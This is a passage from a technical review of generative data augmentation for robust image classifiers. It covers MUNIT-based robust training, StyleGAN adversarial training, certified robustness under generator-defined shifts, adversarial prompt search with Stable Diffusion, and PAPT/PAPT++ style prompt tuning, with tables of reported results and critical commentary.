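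### Learning from unmatched collections

Photographing the same scene in sunshine and in snow is often impractical. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) need only two collections of images, which don't have to show the same scenes, such as traffic signs in clear weather and other traffic signs in snow. They use MUNIT, an existing system that translates images between the styles of two collections. MUNIT combines autoencoders with GANs and separates each image's content from its conditions. To make a snowy version of a clear image, it keeps the content and combines it with a new code for the conditions. In these experiments, the code has two to eight numbers, each limited to a fixed range.

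Robey and colleagues offer three ways to train a classifier with the frozen generator. All three also include the original images in the loss:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws $k$ random codes and trains on all the resulting images.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random codes and trains only on those with the highest loss. In the published procedure, it compares the total loss over a batch.
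- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes $k$ gradient steps on the code to raise the loss, then trains on the result.

MDA never uses the classifier's loss to choose an image, so it serves as a control without classifier feedback for the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven shifts. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and CURE-TSR contains images of traffic signs under graded levels of bad weather and other disturbances.

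| Shift | ERM | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high brightness | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, low to high brightness | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
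| Average | 49.0 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 64.2 |

Using the generator at random (MDA) raised average accuracy by 19.5 points. Choosing the hardest random codes added about one more point, while searching for codes by gradient (MAT) gave accuracy more than four points lower than MDA. But MAT was by far the best method for brightness shifts on GTSRB, so the ranking depends on the shift.

A separate test on SVHN brightness varied $k$. With $k=1$, MRT uses a single random code and is the same procedure as MDA. MRT scored 81.2% and MDA 81.7%, so a difference of half a point may be chance. With 20 codes, MRT reached 83.2%, so the search added at most two points. MAT fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.6% with five. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging conditions. The steps may also lead to codes that make the generator produce poor images, as in Wong and Kolter's spike.

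The quality of the generator mattered more. Robey and colleagues saved copies of MUNIT at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and trained classifiers with each. The 10-step copy produced only noise, and training with it gave no real improvement over ERM. Classifier accuracy rose as the generator improved.

### Searching StyleGAN's controls

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN, a GAN with controls at every layer. StyleGAN learns from ordinary photographs rather than from examples collected for a particular shift. In bedroom images, the early layers' style inputs determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers' determine the furniture, and the late layers' determine colours and materials. Separate noise inputs change fine detail.

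The search starts from a generated image with style $s$ and noise $\eta$. It finds the class $c$ that the classifier considers least likely and adjusts the style to make that class more likely:

$$s \leftarrow s - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_s\, \ell\big(\theta;(G(s,\eta),\,c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, and a matching rule updates the noise. Poursaeed and colleagues stop the updates as soon as the classifier is wrong, rather than limiting the changes with an explicit radius. They keep only the adversarial images that fooled the classifier in fewer than about ten steps, and train on half adversarial and half clean images.

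To check the labels, three people judged each of 4,800 altered images, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of them. This is much better evidence of label preservation than an average reconstruction error, because it concerns the images that the search found.

On LSUN, a large photo collection, accuracy in recognising ten kinds of scene rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. Adversarial training with small pixel changes lowered it to 88.4% or 87.8%, depending on the number of steps, according to the paper's *Supplementary Material*. In a test of real shift, the classifier learned to tell cats from cars on LSUN and then classified ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet and from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. The method seems to have made the classifier slightly better in general, with little extra benefit under shift. The shift was also mild,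 lowering the ordinary classifier's accuracy by less than three points.

Poursaeed and colleagues do not report training on random StyleGAN images, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to their result. They note that an earlier StyleGAN method by Gowal and colleagues could do worse than random sampling on coloured digits when the training data were unbiased.

### Naming the attributes that may change

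A designer may know that an object's size or material will vary without having any images from the target domain. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, an earlier project than ALT, start from a list of such attributes. They train a GAN called AttGAN on the source domain to redraw an image with a different attribute list $\alpha'$ in place of the original $\alpha$. They then choose $\alpha'$ to minimise

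$$\ell_{\text{cls}} - \beta\Big(\lambda_1\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha'\|_2^2\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the new image, $h$ gives the classifier's features, and $\beta$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The term $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, plus a penalty if the prediction changes. Although Gokhale and colleagues present the method as worst-case training, this search keeps the classification loss low. It looks for images that are unfamiliar but still easy to recognise, which makes it closer to L2D than to ADA.

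Each picture in the CLEVR-Singles test set is a computer rendering of one block, and the task is to name the block's colour. In the harder version, all the training blocks are in the northern half of the scene and all the test blocks are in the southern half. Accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training, 65.0% with ADA, 65.5% with M-ADA and 69.5% with AttGAN. The generator had no examples of blocks in the south, so some of the benefit probably came from general variety in the images it produced.

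The weight $\beta$ controls how much the images differ from the originals. When Gokhale and colleagues set it too high, AttGAN produced several blocks of different colours in one picture, so the single colour label no longer described the image.

A learned generator is unnecessary when a formula describes the change. Gokhale and colleagues applied their search to rotation, shifting and scaling of MNIST digits, using exact geometric operations. Accuracy on digits with all three changes rose from 21.9% to 41.4%. It reached 39.4% with images from Wong and Kolter's learned generator, which had trained on examples of these same changes.

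### Using the generator without raising the loss

Random codes work nearly as well as adversarial ones in many of these tests, so other uses of a learned generator are worth considering. Generative Interpolation, which Bai, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a StyleGAN on one source domain and then fine-tunes copies of it on the others. Because the copies share a starting point, averaging their weights in different proportions still produces working generators, with styles between or around those of the sources. The designer chooses the proportions without using the classifier's loss. The method needs at least two source domains, so it can't be used for single-source domain generalisation.

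Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), uses the generator to impose a constraint. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss, but its predictions for an image and for the generator's version of it must differ by no more than a small margin. The weight on this constraint rises automatically while the classifier violates it.

Coloured MNIST shows why this can work better than just adding images. Colour predicts the correct label in training but the wrong one in the hardest test, and because many labels are deliberately wrong, the best achievable accuracy is 75%. The generator redraws a red 5 as a green 5, and the constraint requires the same prediction for both. Average accuracy over three tests was 68.5%, compared with 58.1% when the constraint had a fixed weight and 48.3% when the generated images were only extra training data. No competing method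 without the generator exceeded 40.7%. Changing how the classifier learns from the images made a large difference, as it did with the weight averaging that Cho and Chunara tested.

### Proving that a set contains no mistakes

When an adversary fails to find an image that fools the classifier, it may simply have missed one. Formal verification removes this doubt by proving that every code within the radius gives the right answer. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, developed a method for doing this, which also forms a chapter of Robey's thesis. For one image, it works as follows:

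1. Join the generator and the classifier into a single network that takes a code and returns a class.
2. Replace each curved function in the network with a region between straight lines that contains the whole curve. Image generators often end in such a function, the sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Ask a solver whether any code within the radius can lead to a wrong class in this looser network. If none can, the real network is safe too, because the regions include everything it can do.
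4. If the solver finds such a code, try it on the real network. If the mistake is genuine, stop.
5. If not, tighten the regions around that point and return to step 3.

Tightening the regions only where a false alarm occurred keeps the problem small enough to solve. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues proved robustness more often than earlier verifiers did. They also found that classifiers trained to account for the shift had much higher certified robustness.

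The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If its snow looks nothing like real snow, the classifier may be provably safe on the generated images and still fail on photographs of real snow. A genuine mistake in step 4 may also be caused by the generator, because the image may no longer show its class. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at the image to find out which network failed.

Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, a method that takes less computation, which adds random noise to the code many times and takes the most common prediction. A large enough majority guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no code within a certain distance changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, they could certify 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9. They could certify none at 10.2, although adversarial training had 55.6% accuracy when they searched for codes within that radius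 that caused errors. The noise level used for certification also lowered accuracy on the three unseen corruptions to 65.0%, below that of ordinary training.

Exact verification remains difficult even for simple images. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark for this kind of problem, in which the shift was a slant applied to MNIST digits.

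### Beyond the examples

A generator needs examples of a variation to learn it, so someone must already know that a shift such as snow will be a problem and have images of it. For the seven shifts in the table above, Robey and colleagues trained the generator on unlabelled images from the target domain's own training set. This is a weaker test than domain generalisation, but they also ran several stricter tests.

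In one experiment, the generator learned from traffic signs with no disturbance (level 0) and mild disturbance (level 2), and classifiers were then tested on harsher levels. The ERM classifier trained on labelled images from both levels, while MRT had labels only for level 0.

| Disturbance | ERM, level 3 | MRT, level 3 | ERM, level 5 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 70.7 |
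| Haze | 55.2 | 83.9 | 47.5 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 87.9 | 90.5 | 78.8 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 72.7 | 80.7 | 66.9 | 74.8 |

At level 5, MRT led by 8 to 23 points. This is good evidence that the learned variation extends to greater strengths, which is useful because pictures of light snow are easier to find than pictures of a blizzard. But Robey and colleagues did not report MDA here, so the gain may come from the generator's variety instead of the search.

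A generator can also apply a variation it has learned to classes it wasn't trained on. Robey and colleagues trained generators on images from ten ImageNet classes and corrupted versions of those images, then used the generators to train classifiers for 50 other classes. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% in bright conditions and from 20.9% to 31.1% in snow. Their comparison with AugMix is less convincing. Something probably went wrong in AugMix's training or testing, because it scored about 1% on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes.

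The benefit shrinks when the new images are very different from those the generator learned from. With MDA, a generator that learned snow from ImageNet raised accuracy on snowy traffic signs from 52.0% to 62.2%. A generator that learned snow from the traffic signs themselves raised it to 74.5%, more than twice the gain.

Two generators can also work in sequence, with one changing the brightness and the other adding fog. On ImageNet pictures with both changes, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 58.8%, although no training image had both. On pictures with fog and altered contrast, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, which is still poor.

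It is harder to protect a classifier against kinds of change that were not used in training. Wong and Kolter's gain on unseen corruptions was large, but one of those corruptions, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur that their generator had seen. AugMix also reached 82.9% without seeing any of the corruptions. Gokhale and colleagues found a similar pattern with scripted edits on CIFAR-10-C. Searching only over amounts of blur raised accuracy on weather corruptions from 70.6% to 78.4%, perhaps because fog and snow also hide fine detail. Accuracy on noise, which adds fine detail, rose only from 45.5% to 49.3%.

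Poursaeed and colleagues found that StyleGAN's broader controls gave some protection against attacks not used in training. Average accuracy against four such attacks, including recolouring and bending the image, was 42.1%, compared with 36.5% for the best alternative. These attacks are deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well it would handle changes in weather or location.

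Robey's thesis reports a more demanding test on PACS, which has four styles of image: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The generator and the classifier were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With sketches as the unseen style, the constraint on predictions gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for ERM and 78.6% for the best competing method. Learning to ignore the differences between photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same classes evidently helped the classifier recognize sketches. With paintings as the unseen style, accuracy was 80.6%, below ERM's 83.2%.

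## Searching for prompts that produce hard images

To learn what snow looks like, the generators in Robey and colleagues' experiments needed pictures of snow. A text-to-image model needs no such examples from the designer, because its developers have already trained it on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The designer only has to decide which pictures to request. A person or a language model can write the prompts, but neither can easily tell which images the classifier will get wrong. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, used the classifier's own loss to find the prompts. Their method leaves the text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged:

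1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Search for a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw images with a high loss, while an object mask or a depth map preserves the label.
3. Generate extra training images with that prompt.
4. Train the classifier on the original and extra images together.

### Holding the label in place

For classification, the method keeps the object and redraws everything else. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, $z_t$. After every step, the method overwrites the object's region with the original object, blurred by the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

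$$z_t \leftarrow m\odot z_t^{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\odot z_t$$

Here $m$ is the object's mask, shrunk to the size of the compressed image. The method also pastes the object's original pixels over the finished picture. Unlike Cruz and Cardoso's background generator, which received only random numbers, the diffusion model receives the object at every step and can draw a background that fits it.

The second task was depth estimation, in which a network predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. The label is a depth map of the whole image, so there is no single object to preserve. Yeo and colleagues used ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that takes a depth map alongside the prompt and generates a new room with the same geometry. They found that the ControlNet for segmentation maps did not follow its input closely enough to produce useful training data.

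### Following the loss back to the prompt

Gradient ascent can't adjust words, because there is nothing halfway between "snow" and "sand". But Stable Diffusion converts each word into a vector, called its embedding, and vectors can change gradually. The method therefore adds $n$ invented words to the prompt and searches for their embeddings $w = (w_1,\dots,w_n)$. Write $c_w$ for the resulting prompt and $g(y,c_w)$ for the images that the generator draws from it, where $y$ includes the mask or depth map. The search solves

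$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g(y,c_w)}\big[\ell(\theta;(\tilde x,y))\big].$$

Yeo and colleagues call the results Adversarial Prompts. Every denoising step uses the prompt, so the gradient has to pass back through all of them. If step $t$ computes $z_{t-1}=F_t(z_t,c_w)$ and there are $T$ steps, then

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial w}.$$

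Searching for prompts takes a lot of computation. Using only five denoising steps reduced this and made the search more stable, but one search for depth estimation still took about half an hour on a data-centre GPU. The first depth network needed 32 such searches, or about 16 hours, before it could start training on the new images.

The same prompt generates many images, so the search has to find a condition that is hard in general, such as an odd style, rather than a trick that works on one image. The drawback is that people can't read the resulting prompt, because its embeddings need not match any real words.

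*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) runs a similar search, but to lower a classifier's loss instead of raising it. It adjusts one invented word so that a prompt for an ambiguous class such as "kite" produces the intended kind of kite. Using more invented words made the images match the class less well. Yeo and colleagues used five for Waterbirds, ten for iWildCam and up to 32 for depth, which gave their adversary more freedom but may also have made the label harder to preserve.

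### Steering towards a known target

Stable Diffusion can draw countless things that a classifier will never meet. To narrow the search, Yeo and colleagues added a term based on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. If $E_t$ and $E_i$ are CLIP's text and image networks, $e_t$ is the average vector of some descriptions of the target domain and $e_i$ is the average vector of some unlabelled target images, the search becomes

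$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ell(\theta;(\tilde x,y)) + \lambda_t\,\|E_t(c_w)-e_t\|_2^2 - \lambda_i\cos\big(E_i(\tilde x),e_i\big)\Big].$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_i$ set the strength of the two kinds of guidance, and either can be zero. The resulting prompts are called Guided Adversarial Prompts. For iWildCam, the first 2,000 of 10,000 updates left out the classifier's loss so that the prompt could get close to the target before the adversarial search began.

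Guidance reduces the coverage gap by moving the ambiguity set towards the target, but it only works if someone has already described or photographed the target. A gain from guided prompts therefore shows that the classifier can adapt to a known shift, not that it will cope with an unexpected one.

The main baseline that doesn't use classifier feedback to find hard images is ALIA, which Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023. ALIA captions images from the target domain, uses a language model to summarise the captions as a few descriptions of settings that don't mention the class, and uses these descriptions as prompts. For Waterbirds, they included "standing in the snow in a forest" and "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background".

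### The elephant beside the giraffe

The mask keeps the giraffe intact, but it can't stop Stable Diffusion from drawing an elephant next to it. Maximising cross-entropy on iWildCam produced extra animals in this way. Yeo and colleagues think the guidance contributed, because most of their target photographs probably contained animals, so the average vector $e_i$ partly represented "animal" as well as the place.

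They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that is lowest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_\theta(k\mid\tilde x)$$

An example with the seven iWildCam classes shows why this helps. Suppose one candidate image has a clear elephant beside the giraffe, and the classifier gives "elephant" a probability of 0.97 and each other class 0.005. In another candidate, tall grass hides most of the giraffe's outline, and the classifier gives every class a probability of one seventh.

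| Candidate image | Cross-entropy for "giraffe" (search maximises) | Uniform loss (search minimises) |
|---|---|---|
| Added elephant | 5.30 | 4.55 |
| Camouflaged giraffe | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The search finds the elephant when it uses cross-entropy and the camouflage when it uses the uniform loss. Many of the final images do show animals camouflaged in a grassy field. The classifier then trains on these images with the correct label, whereas Lee and colleagues used a similar loss to teach a classifier to be unsure.

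A drawback of the repair is that the search no longer looks for confident mistakes, such as labeling a cow on a beach as something else with high confidence. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator may still add an animal that isn't on the list of classes.

Depth estimation had a different problem, because the search could raise the loss by finding prompts for which ControlNet's images didn't match the depth map. The project page for *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that with more updates, the images of rooms become harder for the network but also lose detail and match their depth maps less closely.

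One remedy was to stop early, when the loss reached a fixed threshold. For the first depth network this was 0.08, about three times its error on the original images. The other was SDEdit, which starts from a noisy copy of the original image instead of pure noise, so the result stays closer to the original. Both remedies limit how far the image can change but don't test whether the label is still right.

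ALIA's usual filter uses a trained classifier's confidence to discard bad images, so it would also have discarded the hard ones that the search was meant to find. Yeo and colleagues turned the filter off for both methods, which may have lowered ALIA's score by a point or two.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

The Waterbirds experiment used a harder training set than Sagawa and colleagues' original. All 1,139 images showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Yeo and colleagues added as many as 839 generated images and tested a ResNet-50 on all four combinations of bird type and background.

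Unguided adversarial prompts did about as well as the single word "nature" when there were few extra images, and worse when there were more. The classifier misclassified the adversarial images, but their strange styles made them look nothing like the land and water in the test set. The worst members of the ambiguity set were therefore far from the target. The word "nature" also provides a little information about the target, since it calls for outdoor scenes.

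ALIA's prompts did better than the prompt "nature", and guided adversarial prompts did best when generated images were scarce. ALIA did worse in that case because it uses the same prompts for both kinds of bird, so many of its images repeat a pairing of bird and background that is already in the training set. Guided adversarial prompts are separate for each class, and the classifier's loss is high only when the background doesn't match the bird. The search therefore finds prompts that put waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

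The best evidence that the classifier's loss matters here comes from a variant that replaces the CLIP guidance. It favours prompts that help Stable Diffusion remove noise from 50 unlabelled pictures showing all four combinations. This variant did at least as well as the CLIP version when it included the adversarial term, but worse than ALIA without it. Accuracy also ranged from 72.7% to 84.0% depending on whether the guidance used text or images and how it measured distance.

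A designer who knows that backgrounds are the problem can generate the missing combinations of bird and background without a search. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) redraws the background of every Waterbirds image with four fixed prompts: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. Half of the resulting images break the correlation. Adversarial search would be more valuable if nobody knew which cue the classifier was using, but the guided version was given descriptions of the relevant backgrounds. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA's class-balanced accuracy in its own Waterbirds experiments was 7% above other augmentation methods, but adding real data gave better overall accuracy.

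### Photographs from new cameras

The iWildCam test is more important because the shift is real. Yeo and colleagues used a subset with 6,000 training photographs, six kinds of animal plus a class for empty scenes, and two test locations not seen in training. They generated 2,224 extra images. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network.

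| Source of the extra images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt ("a camera trap photo of" the animal) | 72.94 | 73.07 |
| Guided adversarial prompts found with the ResNet | 83.97 | 72.61 |
| Guided adversarial prompts found with the ViT | 83.87 | 77.21 |

Guided prompts raised the ResNet's accuracy by 11 points and the ViT's by about 4. Yeo and colleagues conclude that feedback tailors the images to a particular network. The ViT's results support this, since prompts found with the ResNet gave it slightly lower accuracy than the plain prompt did. However, prompts found with the ViT helped the ResNet as much as those found with the ResNet itself.

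Most of the ResNet's gain probably came from the guidance. Yeo and colleagues divided the test photographs by location and by day or night, took 64 from each of the four groups, and searched for one prompt per group. The method therefore had 256 unlabelled photographs from the test locations, while the plain prompt had none. Using such photographs is realistic, because a new camera soon produces plenty of them, but it isn't domain generalisation.

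Guided adversarial prompts also beat ALIA, which did have information about the target, but that comparison changes several things at once, including the form of the guidance and the training recipe. ALIA worked best with 100 passes of training on the combined images, while the adversarial prompts worked best when the researchers retrained only the existing classifier's last layer. Testing CLIP guidance on iWildCam without the adversarial term would help isolate that term's effect, but this test is missing.

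The unguided prompts are better evidence that the search itself helps. They often put the animals in snow, while the guided images showed grass, but they still helped more than the plain prompt. With 556 extra images, they also beat ALIA and nearly matched the guided version. Reducing the number of images from 2,224 to 556 lowered the scores of the two adversarial methods by 1 to 3 points and ALIA's by 9. As in Tripathi and colleagues' digit experiment, choosing hard images reduced the number needed. However, four adversarial prompts offer more variety than one plain prompt, and Yeo and colleagues did not test four random prompts here.

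### Depth estimation and random prompts

The depth experiments did include a proper no-feedback control, which used random prompts made by drawing embeddings from the same range as real words. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) for two networks: a U-Net trained on indoor photographs from the Taskonomy dataset, and DPT, a transformer trained on a larger mixture. Their errors are on different scales. The 3D corruptions take the shape of the room into account, and Replica is a separate dataset of digitally reconstructed interiors.

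| Extra training images | U-Net, clean | U-Net, Replica | U-Net, common corruptions | U-Net, 3D corruptions | DPT, common corruptions | DPT, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 5.38 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.76 | 3.42 |
| Prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.30 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 5.14 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 3.88 | 3.51 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 5.12 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
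| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 2.59 | 4.96 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| DeepAugment | 2.42 | 5.01 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 2.83 | 3.70 |
| Style changes | 2.42 | 5.16 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 3.10 |

On common corruptions, random prompts did not reduce the U-Net's error, while the search reduced it from 4.93 to 4.36, so the whole improvement came from the search. On 3D corruptions, random prompts alone provided 0.68 of the 0.77 improvement. On Replica, the only test without scripted corruptions, the search improved on random prompts by only 0.02. SDEdit lowered the error there to 4.96, but no run combined SDEdit with random prompts, so it is unclear whether the search contributed.

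The search also made the U-Net 6% worse on clean images, or 10% worse with SDEdit. The methods in the last two rows perform well without using a diffusion model or the network's loss. DeepAugment distorts images inside a network, as in Calian and colleagues' comparison, and the other method repaints them in different styles. Yeo and colleagues describe both as comparable to adversarial prompts, but on common corruptions both methods reduced DPT's error more than twice as much as the prompts did. However, DeepAugment made DPT worse on 3D corruptions.

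Images generated from prompts found for one network were also hard for the other. The U-Net's error rose from 2.55 on original images to 7.63 on images from its own prompts and 7.17 on images from DPT's. The search may have found conditions that are difficult for any depth network. But error would also rise if the generated images no longer matched their depth maps, because every network would then appear wrong.

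Guided prompts helped with some corruptions. With guidance from 100 blurred images, as few as ten generated images greatly reduced the U-Net's error on blur. The prompt "fog" alone produced a light haze, and the adversarial term made it much thicker. Text guidance produced more realistic fog, which was denser further from the camera, but image guidance usually gave lower errors because it copied the even haze of the test images. Neither kind of guidance could make Stable Diffusion reproduce noise, perhaps because the word "noise" is ambiguous and the noisy images shared too many other features.

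### One round or eight

The worst-case objective is a reason to repeat the search, since a classifier that has learned from one set of hard images should have new weaknesses. Yeo and colleagues tested this with the U-Net by running either one round or eight rounds of searching, generating and training. Both versions used the same total number of prompts and training images. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement, and the final error was about the same as in the single-round version.

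This is a fairer test than Volpi and colleagues' comparison of one round with four, where every round also added more images, but it covers only one network and one kind of shift. A failure to find new weaknesses in later rounds does not explain the result. New weaknesses were harder to find after the first round when prompt length was fixed, but Yeo and colleagues used longer prompts in later rounds and kept finding them.

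*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generates new images whenever the classifier stops improving. Instead of searching for prompts, it adds a term to the denoising process that steers sampling towards images the current classifier is uncertain about. Setting the term's weight to zero gives ordinary sampling, so a control without classifier feedback is easy to run.

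### Searching over readable words

Other researchers have kept the prompt in plain language, which lets people see what fools the classifier. Since words have no gradient, the search has to try out candidates. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) looks for the prompt $p$, built from a fixed set of words $W$, that solves

$$\max_p\; \text{ASR}(p)+\lambda\,\text{SEM}(p),\qquad p=\text{Combination}(W).$$

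*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) searches for prompts that produce hard images to test models that handle both images and text. It starts with 20 prompts for each animal and recombines and mutates them over eight generations. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of generated images that fool the classifier, was above 84%. SEM uses CLIP to check that the images still show the intended subject. Words that caused errors include "foggy", "humid" and "stretching".

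The most elaborate version so far dates from November 2026. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, start from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and build on it:

1. A language model proposes edits that add another object, change a description or change the setting.
2. A second language model scores how unexpected each caption is, and the method drops the implausible ones.
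3. A text-to-image model draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find the dragonfly.
5. A ResNet-50 selects the picture with the highest loss, and its caption becomes the starting point for another round.

After three rounds of caption edits, one generated image showed a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy on such images fell by about 45% across several classification datasets, even for networks stronger than the ResNet-50 used to select them. Three rounds took 1.68 minutes per image, whereas one round of LANCE, an earlier method that also edits captions, took 19.35 minutes.

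Some of that drop may reflect ambiguous labels, as with the elephant. The detector confirms that the dragonfly is present, but not that it is the main subject. The first kind of edit deliberately adds a second object, such as a cup, and a classifier that answers "cup" would be marked wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues made the images to test models, so it remains open whether training on them would also help.

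### Better prompts and better targets

Many methods refine prompts without using the classifier's loss. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) has one language model write prompts, a second criticise them and a third decide whether to accept the revision. The criticism, which the paper calls a loss, measures the quality of the prompt, not the difficulty of the image. According to Xu and colleagues, PAPT, an earlier version of the method in PAPT++, learns prompts for varied styles independently of the classifier. Such methods are useful controls because a plain prompt, such as the word "nature", can be a weak baseline. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer text-to-image models need very detailed prompts to produce useful training data.

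In *Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data*, Wang, Mao and colleagues give a reason to seek hard images. They argue that generators trained only to match the target dataset mostly produce easy examples, which the classifier has already learned. The classifier's uncertainty can also determine which parts of an existing image to keep. For street scenes and similar images where every pixel has a label, *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) finds the regions where the network is least certain, leaves them untouched and redraws their surroundings. This places difficult objects in new contexts without the risk that the generator will damage them.

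Targeting images the network is unsure about does not always help, however. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) tested this approach on camouflaged objects, with 4,447 labelled synthetic images for training and 4,040 unlabelled real images as the target. The method grouped the real images into 75 clusters, found those where the network was least sure, and added synthetic images resembling them. All versions shared the same base images and differed only in what they added. The targeted additions did not help. The generator had made its images in advance, so the method could only choose among them, whereas a prompt search can generate new ones in response to the network.

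## Fine-tuning a text-to-image model against the classifier

PAPT++ changes Stable Diffusion's weights so that an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a dog" produces dogs that the classifier tends to misclassify, whereas a prompt search changes only the prompt. PAPT++ succeeds PAPT (progressive adversarial prompt tuning), which the same group presented in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). PAPT is a natural baseline because it never uses the classifier's loss.

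### Styles that must differ from one another

PAPT learns prompt embeddings for a frozen Stable Diffusion model:

1. For each class, learn an embedding that helps the model remove noise from the source domain's images of that class. This class prompt replaces the class name in "a photo of a dog".
2. Start a bank of styles with three ordinary descriptions, such as "watercolor" and "oil painting".
3. Learn an embedding for a new style. One loss term keeps the images close to the class prompt, and another pushes them away from the styles already in the bank.
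4. Add the new style to the bank and repeat. The main experiments use a bank of five.
5. Generate images of every class in these styles, and train the classifier on them together with the source images.

"Adversarial" here describes the contest between a new style and the old ones. The published formula for that contest is flawed because, taken literally, it rewards copying one existing style. PAPT minimises $\sum_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that an image has style $i$ from the bank. These probabilities must add up to one, so no image can be unlike every style. With three styles, an image that resembles all of them equally scores −3.3, while one with probabilities of 98% for watercolour and 1% for each of the others scores −9.2, which counts as better because it is lower. The working code may differ from the formula, since learned styles did raise accuracy.

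Xu and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-18.

| Training images | PACS average | PACS, trained on sketches | VLCS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain only | 46.6 | 27.5 | 62.0 |
| With images from "a photo of a [class]" | 58.8 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| With class prompts and worded styles | 66.3 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| With one learned style as well | 70.2 | 77.6 | 72.5 |
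| With the growing bank of styles | 72.7 | 80.3 | 73.4 |

The plainest prompt provides almost half of the gain on PACS, and three quarters of the gain when the classifier is trained on sketches. A classifier trained on sketches has no photographs in its training data. Stable Diffusion can generate as many as needed, and it may have learned the target styles in pretraining. The learned styles add another 6.4 points on PACS and 4.3 on VLCS. The choice of the first three styles hardly matters, as the PACS average stayed between 72.1% and 72.7% with three different starting sets.

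### Reference images for each class

PAPT++ (2026) replaces the learned prompts with LoRA, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen large model. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, LoRA changes this to $W+UV$, where $U$ is tall and narrow and $V$ is short and wide. A layer with 320 inputs and 320 outputs has 102,400 weights in $W$. PAPT++ uses rank 4, so $U$ and $V$ together would have 2,560. PAPT++ adds these matrices to the self-attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to one another.

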